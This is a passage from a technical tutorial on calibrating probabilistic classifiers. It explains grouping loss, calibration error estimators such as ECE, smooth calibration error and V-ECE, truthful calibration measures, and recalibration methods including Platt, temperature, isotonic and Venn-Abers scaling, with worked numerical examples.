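If the 300 people at 0.30 are again an even mix of true probabilities 0.10 and 0.50, the variance of those probabilities is 0.20² = 0.04. This group, the only one that looked perfectly calibrated, then adds 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.012 to the classifier's score, which is more than the entire calibration error of 0.0105.

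A calibration check can't detect differences in probability among people given the same forecast. It uses only forecasts and outcomes, and a randomly chosen member of the group has a 30 percent chance of the event whether everyone's probability is 0.30 or half are at 0.10 and half at 0.50. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. The overall score doesn't reveal these differences either. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) points out that a classifier with a Brier score of 0.15 could have the best possible probabilities or poor ones.

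Detecting grouping loss requires the classifier's inputs. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a decision tree to split cases with similar forecasts into regions with different event rates. They fit the tree on one half of the data and measure the rates on the other. If a forecast of 0.70 covers two equally large regions with rates of 0.60 and 0.80, the grouping loss there is at least 0.01. The method also subtracts the variation that chance and binning would produce. It gives only a lower bound, because cases within a region may still have different event probabilities.

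The same calculation works for the 922 elevated mammograms that Ambinder and colleagues followed up. A forecast of 10.6 percent for all of them would have a Brier score of about 0.095. Splitting the examinations by history of surgery and biopsy clips gives a grouping loss of about 0.0015 after the correction for chance. This is less than 2 percent of the score, yet the forecast would be about double the correct value for a third of the examinations. When events are rare, the grouping loss can be small even if the relative errors are large.

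Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers and found substantial grouping loss in most of them on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects. They found little or none on ordinary photographs like those in the training data. After recalibration, one network looked calibrated overall but was strongly overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others. Similarly, a language model that sorted questions by topic had grouping loss on topics it had not been trained on, with no evidence of it on the others. A good calibration curve is thus weakest as evidence about individual cases when the inputs differ from the training data.

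### Calibrated relative to what?

How the score divides between these terms depends on the information available. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove that the two-part split holds at any "information level". The expected score is the divergence from the best forecast available at that level, plus the uncertainty that remains there. For example, 0.30 is the right probability if we know only that a person received a forecast of 0.30, but if we also know which half of the group she belongs to, it is wrong and the 0.012 counts as error. Likewise, additional inputs can reduce the "irreducible" loss.

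Recalibration works only at the lowest of these levels because it uses the forecast and not the inputs. In simulations with known true probabilities, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado found that recalibrating a model brought its calibration error close to zero but left its grouping loss almost unchanged. The grouping loss fell substantially when they gave the model a second input and rose when they rounded its scores.

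Averaging two models raises the same issue, because the average discards some of the information in the pair of forecasts. In an example from the same paper, each of two models gives either 0.25 or 0.75, and the four combinations are equally common. The event never happens when both give 0.25, always happens when both give 0.75, and happens half the time when they disagree. Each model is calibrated on its own. When the first gives 0.75, for instance, the event rate is the average of 0.5 and 1, which is 0.75. But the average of the two forecasts is not calibrated, because the event always happens when it is 0.75 and never happens when it is 0.25.

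| Forecast | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either model alone | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.188 |
| Average of the two | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.156 |
| Average, recalibrated | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |

The average has a better score and worse calibration. The models use different evidence, so their agreement should push the forecast beyond 0.75, but an average can't go beyond the forecasts it combines. The score improves because the Brier score of an average of two models equals the mean of their scores minus a quarter of the mean squared difference between their forecasts. It therefore can't be worse than that mean, though it can be worse than the better model's score.

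For forecasts of continuous quantities, *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) cites a proof by Hora that any nontrivial average of two different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. But real models are often overconfident, and averaging their forecasts can then improve calibration by pulling extreme forecasts towards the middle. *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports theory and evidence from Hora for this, but warns that the average may stay overconfident if the forecasters are too alike.

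In Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's test on German credit data, averaging did not harm calibration as it did in their example. Over 100 random splits, the average of a logistic regression and a random forest had a calibration error of 0.007, compared with 0.008 and 0.012 for the two models alone. Its Brier score was also slightly better than either model's. These differences are small compared with the variation between splits. Averaging can therefore improve or worsen calibration, so the combined forecast is worth checking even if every component has passed its own calibration check.

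### Comparing two models

Scores from different populations are hard to compare because the uncertainty term differs. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* reports simulations in which perfect predictions had a median Brier score of 0.168 in one population, while predictions 0.1 too high had a median of 0.064 in another.

In the running example, the classifier's average squared error is 0.471 among people who have the event and 0.067 among those who do not. If the classifier is used in a population with a base rate of 0.05, and its forecasts keep the same distribution within each of these two classes, its Brier score falls from 0.152 to 0.087. This drop is misleading, because the classifier now does worse than giving everyone a forecast of 0.05, which would score 0.048. Prati and Johari (2026) prove in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* that a measure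 of this type is unaffected by the base rate only if it depends solely on the two within-class errors.

Two models scored on the same cases have the same uncertainty, so any difference in their scores comes from resolution and calibration error. A second model for the 1,000 people might give 0.15 to 800 of them, of whom 120 have the event, and 0.45 to the other 200, of whom 90 do. It is perfectly calibrated and has a resolution of 0.0144, so its Brier score is 0.1515, the same as the first classifier's. Its log loss is better, at 0.476 compared with 0.489 for the first classifier.

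If the forecasts have to be used as they are, the second model is the better choice, or at least no worse. With enough held-out data to recalibrate, the first is better because both of its scores would then fall below the second model's, which recalibration cannot improve.

The first classifier's advantage after recalibration holds for every strictly proper score. Its forecasts can be used to imitate the second model by assigning 0.45 to everyone in the top group and a random third of the middle group, and 0.15 to everyone else. The imitation has the same group sizes and expected event rates as the second model. Bröcker calls one forecast "sufficient" for another when it can be used to imitate the other in this way, and proves that a sufficient forecast has at least as much resolution as the other under any proper score. If neither model's forecasts can be used to imitate the other's, the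 ranking may depend on the scoring rule even after perfect recalibration.

Choosing a classifier by calibration error alone is worse than choosing by the score, because giving everyone the base rate would always win or tie. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) describes a less obvious case in published research on image classifiers. Gupta and Ramdas had compared recalibration methods by calibration error, and the method they ranked best was a form of histogram binning, which replaces forecasts with the event frequencies in their bins. Resin scored the same predictions on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, and averaged the results over seven networks. The method cut the calibration error from 0.039 to 0.003 but also cut the resolution from 0.702 to 0.128. The Brier score rose from 0.327 to 0.865, and accuracy dropped from 77.5 to 48.3 percent. Rescaling each image's probabilities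 to add up to one, which the method had left out, lowered the Brier score only to 0.532.

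## Measuring miscalibration from a finite sample

Forecasts with a low calibration error can still be useless, but anyone who plans to take a model's probabilities at face value needs to know how far off they are. In the table of 1,000 cases, we can measure this by counting outcomes, because the classifier uses only three forecasts and many people share each one. Most models give nearly every case its own forecast, such as 0.2983 or 0.3017, so each of these forecasts has a single outcome, 0 or 1, and no frequency to compare it with.

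### Reliability diagrams and ECE

The usual solution is to group test cases with similar forecasts into bins, often 10 or 15 of them. The bins either have equal width (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) or contain equal numbers of cases. Plotting the observed frequency of the event in each bin against the average forecast gives a reliability diagram, where a calibrated model's points lie close to the diagonal.

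The running example has points at (0.05, 0.10), (0.30, 0.30) and (0.90, 0.60). The first point is above the diagonal because those forecasts are too low, and the last is well below it because those forecasts are too high.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (share of cases in the bin) × |observed frequency − average forecast|.

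For the running example, the binned ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.06. The forecasts are off by six percentage points on average, and the 100 people at 0.90 contribute half of that. The largest gap in any bin, 0.30, is the maximum calibration error, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests for applications where a large local error would be dangerous. The same tutorial describes binned ECE as the measure commonly reported in scientific papers.

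"ECE" can also mean the population average of |P(Y = 1 | f(X)) − f(X)|, which the binned estimate is meant to approximate. The binned estimate can be much too high or much too low.

### What goes wrong with bins

Bins that are too wide hide errors. If the running example had a single bin, the errors in the low and high groups would cancel and the ECE would be 0. Small changes in the number of bins can also change the result. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* includes a set of 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, whose reliability diagram looks very different with 9, 10 or 11 bins.

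Narrow bins contain few cases, so chance moves the observed frequency away from the forecast. ECE averages the absolute gaps, so these chance errors add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model predicts 0.10 for 600 people, 0.30 for 300 and 0.60 for 100. Its ECE on a sample of this size averages about 0.016. With only 100 people in the same proportions, the average is about 0.05, nearly as high as the 0.06 of the miscalibrated classifier. An ECE of 0.05 is therefore hard to interpret without the sample size and the number of bins.

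Two papers offer partial remedies. In simulations based on image classifiers, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that bins with equal numbers of cases consistently did better than bins of equal width. The best method overall, ECE-sweep, keeps adding bins as long as the observed frequency rises from each bin to the next. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) instead subtracts an estimate of the noise from each squared gap, which lowers the estimated squared calibration error in the running example from 0.0105 to about 0.0100. With this correction, the number of cases needed grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than linearly.

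A tiny change in the forecasts can also cause a large change in ECE. Suppose a software update changes each of the 300 forecasts of 0.30 by a different amount, too small to affect any decision. If ECE is computed at exact forecast values, each of these forecasts is now compared only with its own outcome. The gap is about 0.70 for the 90 events and 0.30 for the 210 non-events, so ECE rises from 0.06 to 0.186.

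More data does not always prevent this. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equally common inputs, one that never leads to the event and one that always does. A forecast of 0.5 for both is calibrated. Changing the forecasts to 0.499 and 0.501, respectively, raises the ECE from 0 to 0.499, even with unlimited data. The binned ECE is 0 with an odd number of equal-width bins and 0.499 with an even number, because only an even number puts a boundary at 0.5.

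*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no method can reliably estimate even the squared version of ECE from a finite sample without assuming something about the data.

### Letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, make the natural assumption that the event does not become less frequent as the forecast probability rises. This lets them replace hand-picked bins with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls. They call the result a CORP diagram.

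The fitting procedure is called pool-adjacent-violators. It sorts the cases by forecast and starts with the raw outcomes. Whenever a value is higher than the next one, it pools the two and replaces each with their average, continuing until no value is higher than the next. If five cases in order have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the second and third are out of order, so the fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. Each run of equal fitted values acts as a bin, and the analyst has no settings to choose.

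One of the forecasts for Niamey came from the European weather centre's ensemble, which runs many simulations and reports the share that produce rain. The CORP curve is flat at 0.125 for forecasts from about 0.17 to 0.38, and at 0.481 for forecasts from about 0.40 to 0.81. The ensemble's Brier score was 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always giving the base rate. Replacing its forecasts with the fitted values lowers the score to 0.200, so the forecasts contained useful information despite their poor calibration. The improvement is somewhat overstated, because the curve was fitted and scored on the same 86 days. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that isotonic regression always has zero calibration error on the data used to fit it.

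In the running example, the frequencies already rise with the forecasts, so the fit changes nothing and the calibration error equals Murphy's, 0.0105. Swapping the forecasts 0.05 and 0.90 would make the frequencies fall as the forecasts rise, and the CORP curve would be a flat line at 0.21. CORP's discrimination would then be zero, while Murphy's resolution would stay at 0.0249. Zero discrimination is reasonable for a model that ranks people backwards, but the flat line also hides the information in its forecasts.

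A reliability diagram should show how much its points could vary by chance. Consistency bands show where the curve would probably lie if the model were calibrated. In the running example, the approximate 90 percent bands are 0.035 to 0.065 at a forecast of 0.05, 0.26 to 0.34 at 0.30, and 0.85 to 0.95 at 0.90. The observed frequencies of 0.10 at the lowest forecast and 0.60 at the highest are well outside these bands, so chance is a poor explanation for them. Confidence bands surround the observed curve and show which true frequencies are plausible. At a forecast of 0.90, the confidence band is roughly 0.52 to 0.68. Both kinds of band assume independent cases, which is doubtful for rain on consecutive days.

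### Distance from calibration

A different way to avoid the jumps is to ask how far the model is from the nearest calibrated one. Błasiok and colleagues define the distance from calibration as

dCE(f) = the smallest average of |f(X) − g(X)| over all perfectly calibrated models g.

In the example with two inputs, the forecasts 0.499 and 0.501 are within 0.001 of a calibrated model, so the distance is tiny even though the ECE is nearly a half. ECE measures how much the forecasts would change if we corrected each one to its observed frequency, while the distance is the smallest change that produces a calibrated model, even if that change discards information.

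Correcting the running example's forecasts moves them by 0.06 on average, but another calibrated model may be closer to the original forecasts. For example, a model could forecast 0.475 for 40 people from the low group, 32 of whom had the event, and 40 from the high group, 6 of whom did. That forecast is correct for these 80 people because 38 of them had the event. The remaining low group has 28 events among 560 people and the remaining high group has 54 among 60, so their forecasts of 0.05 and 0.90 are also correct. The average change is only 0.034.

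This closer model exists only if the inputs can distinguish those 80 people, so the distance depends on information that is not in a list of forecasts and outcomes. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing the distance exactly is NP-hard even with that information, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Błasiok and colleagues also define a lower distance that depends only on the forecasts and outcomes. It is the smallest distance consistent with them, and it is at most 0.034 in the running example.

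The lower distance is closely related to the smooth calibration error (smCE), discussed earlier under training. smCE multiplies each case's error, y − p, by a weight w that varies gradually with the forecast, and w is chosen to make the average as large as possible. If w could change abruptly, smCE would equal ECE. In the running example, w would then be at its limits, 1 at 0.05 and −1 at 0.90, which gives 0.06. But w can't change faster than the forecast does, so it can differ by at most 0.85 between those two forecasts, and the result is 0.03 × 0.85 = 0.0255. Because nearby forecasts get similar weights, small changes in the forecasts can't make smCE jump as they can ECE.

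Błasiok and colleagues prove that

½ × lower distance ≤ smCE ≤ 2 × lower distance, and

lower distance ≤ dCE ≤ 4 × √(lower distance).

They also prove that no measure based only on forecasts and outcomes can avoid the square root. The bounds guarantee that smCE and dCE approach zero together, but can be very loose. For the running example, the smCE of 0.0255 implies only that dCE is between about 0.013 and 0.90, while we already know from the ECE that it is at most 0.06.

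For people who prefer bins, the same paper recommends shifting the boundaries by a random amount and adding the bin width to the binned ECE. The total is an upper bound on the distance, apart from sampling error. With ten equal bins, the total is 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16 for the running example and at least 0.10 for any model. Ten bins are therefore too coarse to certify that a model is within a few percentage points of calibration.

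### Estimating the error on held-out data

Binned ECE overstates small errors because it uses the same outcomes to estimate the correct frequencies and to measure the distance from them. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, separate these steps:

1. Divide the test cases into five parts, and fit a recalibration function on four of them.
2. For each case in the remaining part, check whether the function would raise or lower the forecast p. Record y − p if it would raise it, p − y if it would lower it, and 0 if it would leave it alone.
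3. Repeat with each part held out in turn, and average the results.

If the function raises the forecasts of 0.05 and lowers those of 0.90, the two miscalibrated groups in the running example contribute 0.6 × 0.05 and 0.1 × 0.30, which again add up to 0.06. The group at 0.30 contributes nothing on average, whichever way the function moves it. Moving a miscalibrated forecast in the wrong direction lowers the estimate. The expected estimate therefore can't exceed the true calibration error, although a single estimate can by chance.

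Only the direction of the correction matters here, so even a crude recalibration function can work well. Estimating the squared calibration error is harder because the size of the correction must also be accurate.

Berta and colleagues tested this on the forecasts of 176 two-class models. The true calibration error of a real model is unknown, so they fitted a separate model to the real outcomes and drew new outcomes from its probabilities, which let them calculate the true error. V-ECE typically recovered 84 percent of the absolute error but only 37 percent of the squared error. Held-out estimates of absolute error were too high in 13 to 34 percent of tests, depending on the recalibration function. Most methods that reused the test outcomes gave estimates that were too high in 69 to 98 percent of tests.

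Ordinary binning remains an option with two classes. ECE with 15 equally filled bins was about as accurate as the default V-ECE at estimating the absolute error, and methods that reused the outcomes were better at ranking models by that error. V-ECE's main advantages are that its errors tend to be in a known direction and that it works with more than two classes, where it was the most accurate of the five methods tested. Many of the two-class models were already well calibrated, so the comparison is weaker evidence about badly calibrated ones.

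### Calibration errors that reward dishonesty

A proper score gives a forecaster no reason to report anything but the true probability. Calibration errors with this property are called truthful, but most lack it. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with n cases whose true probabilities are 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1.

An honest forecaster who knows these probabilities reports a different number for every case, so ECE computed at exact forecast values compares each number with a single outcome. Its expected value is about 1/3, however large n is. A forecaster who knows nothing about individual cases and always reports 1/2 has only one group, whose frequency will be close to 1/2. The expected ECE for that forecaster is about 0.33/√n, or 0.01 for 1,000 cases. Using ten bins reduces the honest forecaster's ECE to about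 0.03, which is still three times as high.

Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, show that the smooth calibration error and the distance from calibration have a similar fault. Replacing all the forecasts with their average never increases either measure on any sample, and often lowers it.

Squaring the gap in each bin is not enough to fix this. For a calibrated model, the expected squared gap is inversely proportional to the number of cases in the bin. Weighting by the share of cases cancels this, so every occupied bin adds a similar amount of noise, and a forecaster can still gain by using fewer bins. Hartline and colleagues solve the problem by not dividing by the bin's size at all. They add up the errors p − y in each bin, square the sum, add the squares together and divide by n²:

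truthful error = (1/n²) × Σ over bins (Σ over cases in the bin (p − y))².

If the outcomes are independent and q is the true probability in each case, the expected value is

(1/n²) × Σ over bins (Σ (p − q))² + (1/n²) × Σ over all cases q(1 − q).

The second term is the noise, which is the same however the forecasts divide the cases into bins, because the variances of independent outcomes add up. The first term is zero for honest forecasts and can't be negative, so no other forecasts have a lower expected error. When the bins are equally filled, dividing by the bin size only rescales the error by a constant, so squared binned ECE is already truthful.

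In the example with probabilities from 1/n to 1, the honest forecaster and the one who always says 1/2 now both have an expected error of about 1/(6n). If the cases are instead a random sample from a population with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the honest forecaster's expected error is still 1/(6n), but that of the forecaster who always says 1/2 rises to 1/(4n).

The proof requires bins that do not depend on the outcomes, so it does not cover the bins in a CORP diagram. Hartline and colleagues' own measure uses two bins and averages the error over every possible boundary between them. Truthful error is also harder to interpret than ECE because it is not an average gap in probability. With one bin for each forecast value, the running example has a truthful error of (30² + 0² + 30²)/1,000² = 0.0018, compared with an expected 0.00014 for a calibrated model with the same groups.

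### More than two classes

A model that sorts images into 100 classes reports 100 probabilities for each image, and there are several ways to define calibration for them:

- **Confidence calibration** looks only at the highest probability. Among images where it is 0.60, the model's preferred class is correct 60 percent of the time.
- **Classwise calibration** looks at each class separately. Among images given a 0.10 probability of being a cat, 10 percent are cats, and the same holds for every class and every probability.
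- **Full calibration** looks at the whole list. Among images that received exactly the same list of probabilities, the frequency of every class matches the list.

Full calibration implies the other two, but a model can satisfy both without being fully calibrated. The invented model below makes each of six forecasts for classes A, B and C equally often.

| Forecast (A, B, C) | Observed frequencies (A, B, C) |
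|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.0, 0.6 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 |

None of the six lists of probabilities is correct, but their errors average out. Class A gets 0.6 in two rows, where its frequencies are 0.7 and 0.5, so it occurs 60 percent of the time when its forecast is 0.6. The errors average out in the same way for every other combination of class and probability, and the preferred class is right 60 percent of the time overall.

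Researchers often settle for confidence calibration because binning whole lists of class probabilities requires far too much data. But confidence calibration creates another incentive to misreport. If a model selects an unlikely class on purpose and assigns it a suitably low probability, whether that class is correct becomes more predictable. This reduces the noise, which lowers even the squared error. Lu and colleagues restore truthfulness by adding 1/n times the share of cases in which the selected class was wrong.

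They then tested how much the number of bins matters on 5,000 images from CIFAR-100, the 100-class image set from Resin's comparison. They trained one small network 40 times on different amounts of data, saved versions throughout training, and recalibrated each version by dividing its raw scores by a single fitted number. The table shows the rank correlation between each calibration error and the share of images the versions misclassified.

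| Calibration error | 5 bins | 20 bins | 2,000 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence ECE | −0.277 | −0.009 | 0.972 |
| Squared confidence error | −0.121 | 0.045 | 0.966 |
| Squared confidence error, corrected | 0.272 | 0.691 | 0.998 |
| Squared classwise error | 0.884 | 0.887 | 0.994 |

The more accurate versions almost always had a lower confidence ECE with 2,000 bins but tended to have a higher one with 5. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.285, so a researcher could have reached opposite conclusions from the same forecasts. The squared classwise error gave nearly the same ranking with both bin counts. When Lu and colleagues compared nine different networks, the correlation for confidence ECE fell to 0.604 with 5 bins, but the ranking did not reverse.

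A stable ranking of models may reflect something other than calibration. For a classwise calibrated model, the expected squared classwise error is proportional to the Brier score, so among nearly calibrated models this error mostly reflects how informative the forecasts are. The Brier score can be used directly to rank models this way. Lu and colleagues also limit their guarantee to models that are close to calibrated, and warn that language models may not meet this condition after the later stages of training.

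### What to report

A proper score should come first, because it can't be improved by making the forecasts vaguer. A reliability diagram with uncertainty bands then shows where the forecasts are wrong and in which direction. The diagram should include a histogram of the forecasts, so readers can see that only 100 of the 1,000 people have a forecast of 0.90. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) adds a measure of how informative the forecasts are, and reports that two recalibration methods were much harder to compare without it.

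A calibration error should be reported with the name of its estimator, the sample size and, where relevant, the number and type of bins. For example, "ECE 0.06, one bin for each of three forecast values, 1,000 test cases" is enough for someone else to reproduce the number. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) names its estimator by stating that all its calibration figures use ECE-sweep. With more than two classes, the report should also specify whether the error is confidence, classwise or full. The names of smoothed measures can be ambiguous. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists two different measures called "smooth ECE", and neither is the smooth calibration error.

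## Correcting miscalibration after training

The cheapest way to fix a model's probabilities is to leave the model alone and correct its output. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Hold out labelled cases that the model did not train on.
2. Use them to fit a map from the model's output to a probability, usually by minimising log loss or the Brier score.
3. Test the corrected probabilities on fresh cases that neither the model nor the map has used.

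The first step matters because overconfidence caused by overfitting does not show up on the training cases. The third step matters because a flexible map can look perfectly calibrated on the data used to fit it. A strictly increasing map keeps the cases in the same order, so it leaves the AUC unchanged.

### Platt, temperature and beta scaling

John Platt proposed the oldest of these maps in 1999 for support vector machines. Platt scaling turns a score s into the probability

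σ(a·s + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The method fits a and b by minimising log loss on the held-out cases, so it is logistic regression with a single input. To limit overfitting, Platt also replaced the labels 1 and 0 with values slightly closer to 0.5, which would be 0.995 for the 210 events and 0.001 for the 790 non-events in the running example.

For a model that already outputs probabilities, the natural score is the log odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), because setting a = 1 and b = 0 leaves the forecasts unchanged. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) also tests the scikit-learn version, which uses p itself as the score. In that version, no choice of a and b leaves the forecasts unchanged, so it can worsen the forecasts of a model that was already calibrated.

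Temperature scaling has only one parameter, the temperature T, and outputs σ(z/T). A temperature above 1 pulls every forecast towards 0.5, and a temperature below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. Beta calibration has three parameters and outputs

σ(a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c), with a and b not negative.

This lets it treat forecasts near 0 differently from forecasts near 1. If a = b, it reduces to Platt scaling. The table shows the scores of all three methods on the 1,000 cases of the running example. The methods were fitted to the same cases by minimising log loss with the ordinary labels 0 and 1.

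| Method | Parameters | 0.05 becomes | 0.30 becomes | 0.90 becomes | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.489 |
| Temperature scaling (T = 1.47) | 1 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.462 |
| Platt scaling (a = 0.52, b = −0.57) | 2 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.447 |
| Beta calibration | 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.446 |

Here, temperature scaling pulls every forecast towards 0.5 even though the base rate is 0.21, so its forecasts add up to 261 events instead of 210. Platt scaling can also shift the forecasts up or down, so it gets the total right. Beta calibration matches the observed frequencies exactly, but only because it has three parameters and there are three groups to match.

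These methods need relatively little data. The standard error of Platt's a is about 0.05 with 1,000 cases and would be about 0.15 with 100. The methods fail when the true relation between forecast and frequency has a shape that their formulas can't produce, and more data does not fix that.

### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning sorts the held-out cases into bins by forecast and gives each new case the observed frequency of its bin, without assuming a formula. In the running example, this produces the recalibrated forecasts of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60.

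When a model gives nearly every case a different forecast, as most models do, the method needs much more data than scaling does. If 1,000 cases are split equally among ten bins and the event's true frequency in one bin is 0.30, the estimate for that bin has a standard error of about 0.046. Using fewer bins reduces this noise but discards information, and that kind of loss ruined the forecasts in Resin's comparison.

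Isotonic regression, the method behind CORP diagrams, sets the bins from the data. To recalibrate a classifier, one runs the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm on held-out cases and applies the fitted curve to new forecasts. Suppose six held-out cases have the forecasts and outcomes below.

| Forecast | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
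| Pool the third and fourth | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Add the second | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| Add the fifth | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The third case has a higher value than the fourth, so the algorithm replaces both values with their average, 0.5. The second value is now higher than the third, so the algorithm pools all three cases, and their average is 2/3. That is higher than the fifth value, so the algorithm adds the fifth case to the pool. No value is now higher than the next, so the algorithm stops.

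This map is unreliable at its ends. A new case with a forecast of 0.95 gets a probability of 1 on the evidence of a single held-out case, and its log loss is infinite if the event does not occur. The map is also flat in the middle, so forecasts of 0.20 and 0.70 get the same probability. Centred isotonic regression removes the flat stretch by placing the pooled value of 0.5 at the four cases' average forecast, 0.45, and drawing straight lines to the neighbouring points. A forecast of 0.40 then becomes 0.43, and 0.50 becomes 0.56.

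*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that pool-adjacent-violators and equal-count binning also have theoretical guarantees that hold for many loss functions at once.

### Venn-Abers prediction

Venn-Abers prediction addresses the unreliability of isotonic regression at the lowest and highest scores by fitting the regression twice for every new case. The first fit adds the new case to the held-out data with outcome 0 and gives it the value p₀. The second adds it with outcome 1 instead and gives it the value p₁.

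For the new forecast of 0.95, adding a 0 pulls the case at 0.90 down with it, so p₀ = 0.5. Adding a 1 changes nothing, so p₁ = 1. The usual way to combine them is

p = p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁),

which gives 1/1.5 = 0.67. This is the forecast whose log loss exceeds that of p₁ if the event occurs by the same amount as it exceeds that of p₀ if it does not. The gap between p₀ and p₁ is also informative, because it shrinks as held-out cases accumulate near the new forecast.

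If the new case comes from the same population as the held-out ones, whichever of p₀ and p₁ matches the actual outcome is calibrated. But that one can't be identified until the outcome is known, and the guarantee does not mean that the true conditional probability lies between them. The method needs about as much data as isotonic regression but more computing. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026), it increased the processor time for predictions by 140 percent on average.

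### More than two classes

Temperature scaling extends easily to many classes. It raises each class's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. With T = 2, probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

Dirichlet calibration generalises beta calibration. It takes the logarithms of all K probabilities, multiplies them by a K × K matrix, adds a constant for each class, and converts the results back to probabilities. The matrix lets the calibrated probability of "cat" depend on the original probability of "dog". The map has K(K + 1) parameters, or 10,100 for 100 classes, so it overfits easily. To limit overfitting, its designers added a penalty on the constants and on the matrix entries that link different classes.

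Another option is to recalibrate each class separately against all the others and then rescale the probabilities to add up to one. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *h-calibration* that the rescaling can undo the calibration. They also warn that many recalibration maps change which class gets the highest probability, and that this often lowers accuracy.

### Overconfident networks, then and now

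*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made temperature scaling popular. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found in 2005 that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities for two classes, but Guo and colleagues found that the deeper networks of their time were not well calibrated. The table shows their 15-bin confidence ECE for a small old network and a large newer one on CIFAR-100. Matrix scaling uses the same formula as Dirichlet calibration, but without the penalty.

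| Network | No correction | Temperature | Histogram binning | Isotonic | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | 0.049 | 0.020 | 0.065 | 0.024 | 0.132 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.050 | 0.255 |

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, removed over 90 percent of the ResNet's measured calibration error. Matrix scaling increased the error, which is unsurprising because it fits 10,100 parameters to only 5,000 held-out images. Vector scaling fits a separate multiplier for each class, but the multipliers were nearly equal, so the result was almost the same as with one temperature. These figures cover only the top class's probability, so they don't show whether the other 99 probabilities were calibrated.

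Guo and colleagues linked the overconfidence to deeper and wider networks, to a training technique called batch normalisation, and to weaker penalties on large weights, though they did not claim to have proved the causes. In one training run, the network got better at choosing labels, with its error rate on test images falling from 29 to 27 percent, but its probability estimates got worse, as measured by log loss.

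Later image models are often underconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this on ordinary photographs for ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, all pretrained on a larger image collection. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. The best temperature for a new model could therefore be above or below 1.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea that if one parameter can repair calibration afterwards, training can concentrate on everything else. Engineers usually stop training when the log loss on held-out data is lowest. But the two components of this loss, calibration error and refinement loss, reach their minimums at different times. A network can be growing overconfident while still getting better at distinguishing new cases.

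Berta and colleagues apply temperature scaling after every pass through the training data and keep the version of the model with the lowest held-out loss after the correction. Suppose the held-out log loss is 0.30 after 40 passes, made up of 0.27 refinement loss and 0.03 calibration error, and 0.32 after 80 passes, made up of 0.25 and 0.07. The usual rule is to keep the version with the lowest uncorrected loss, which here is the first. If temperature scaling can remove the calibration error, the second version is better, with a loss of 0.25 compared with 0.27.

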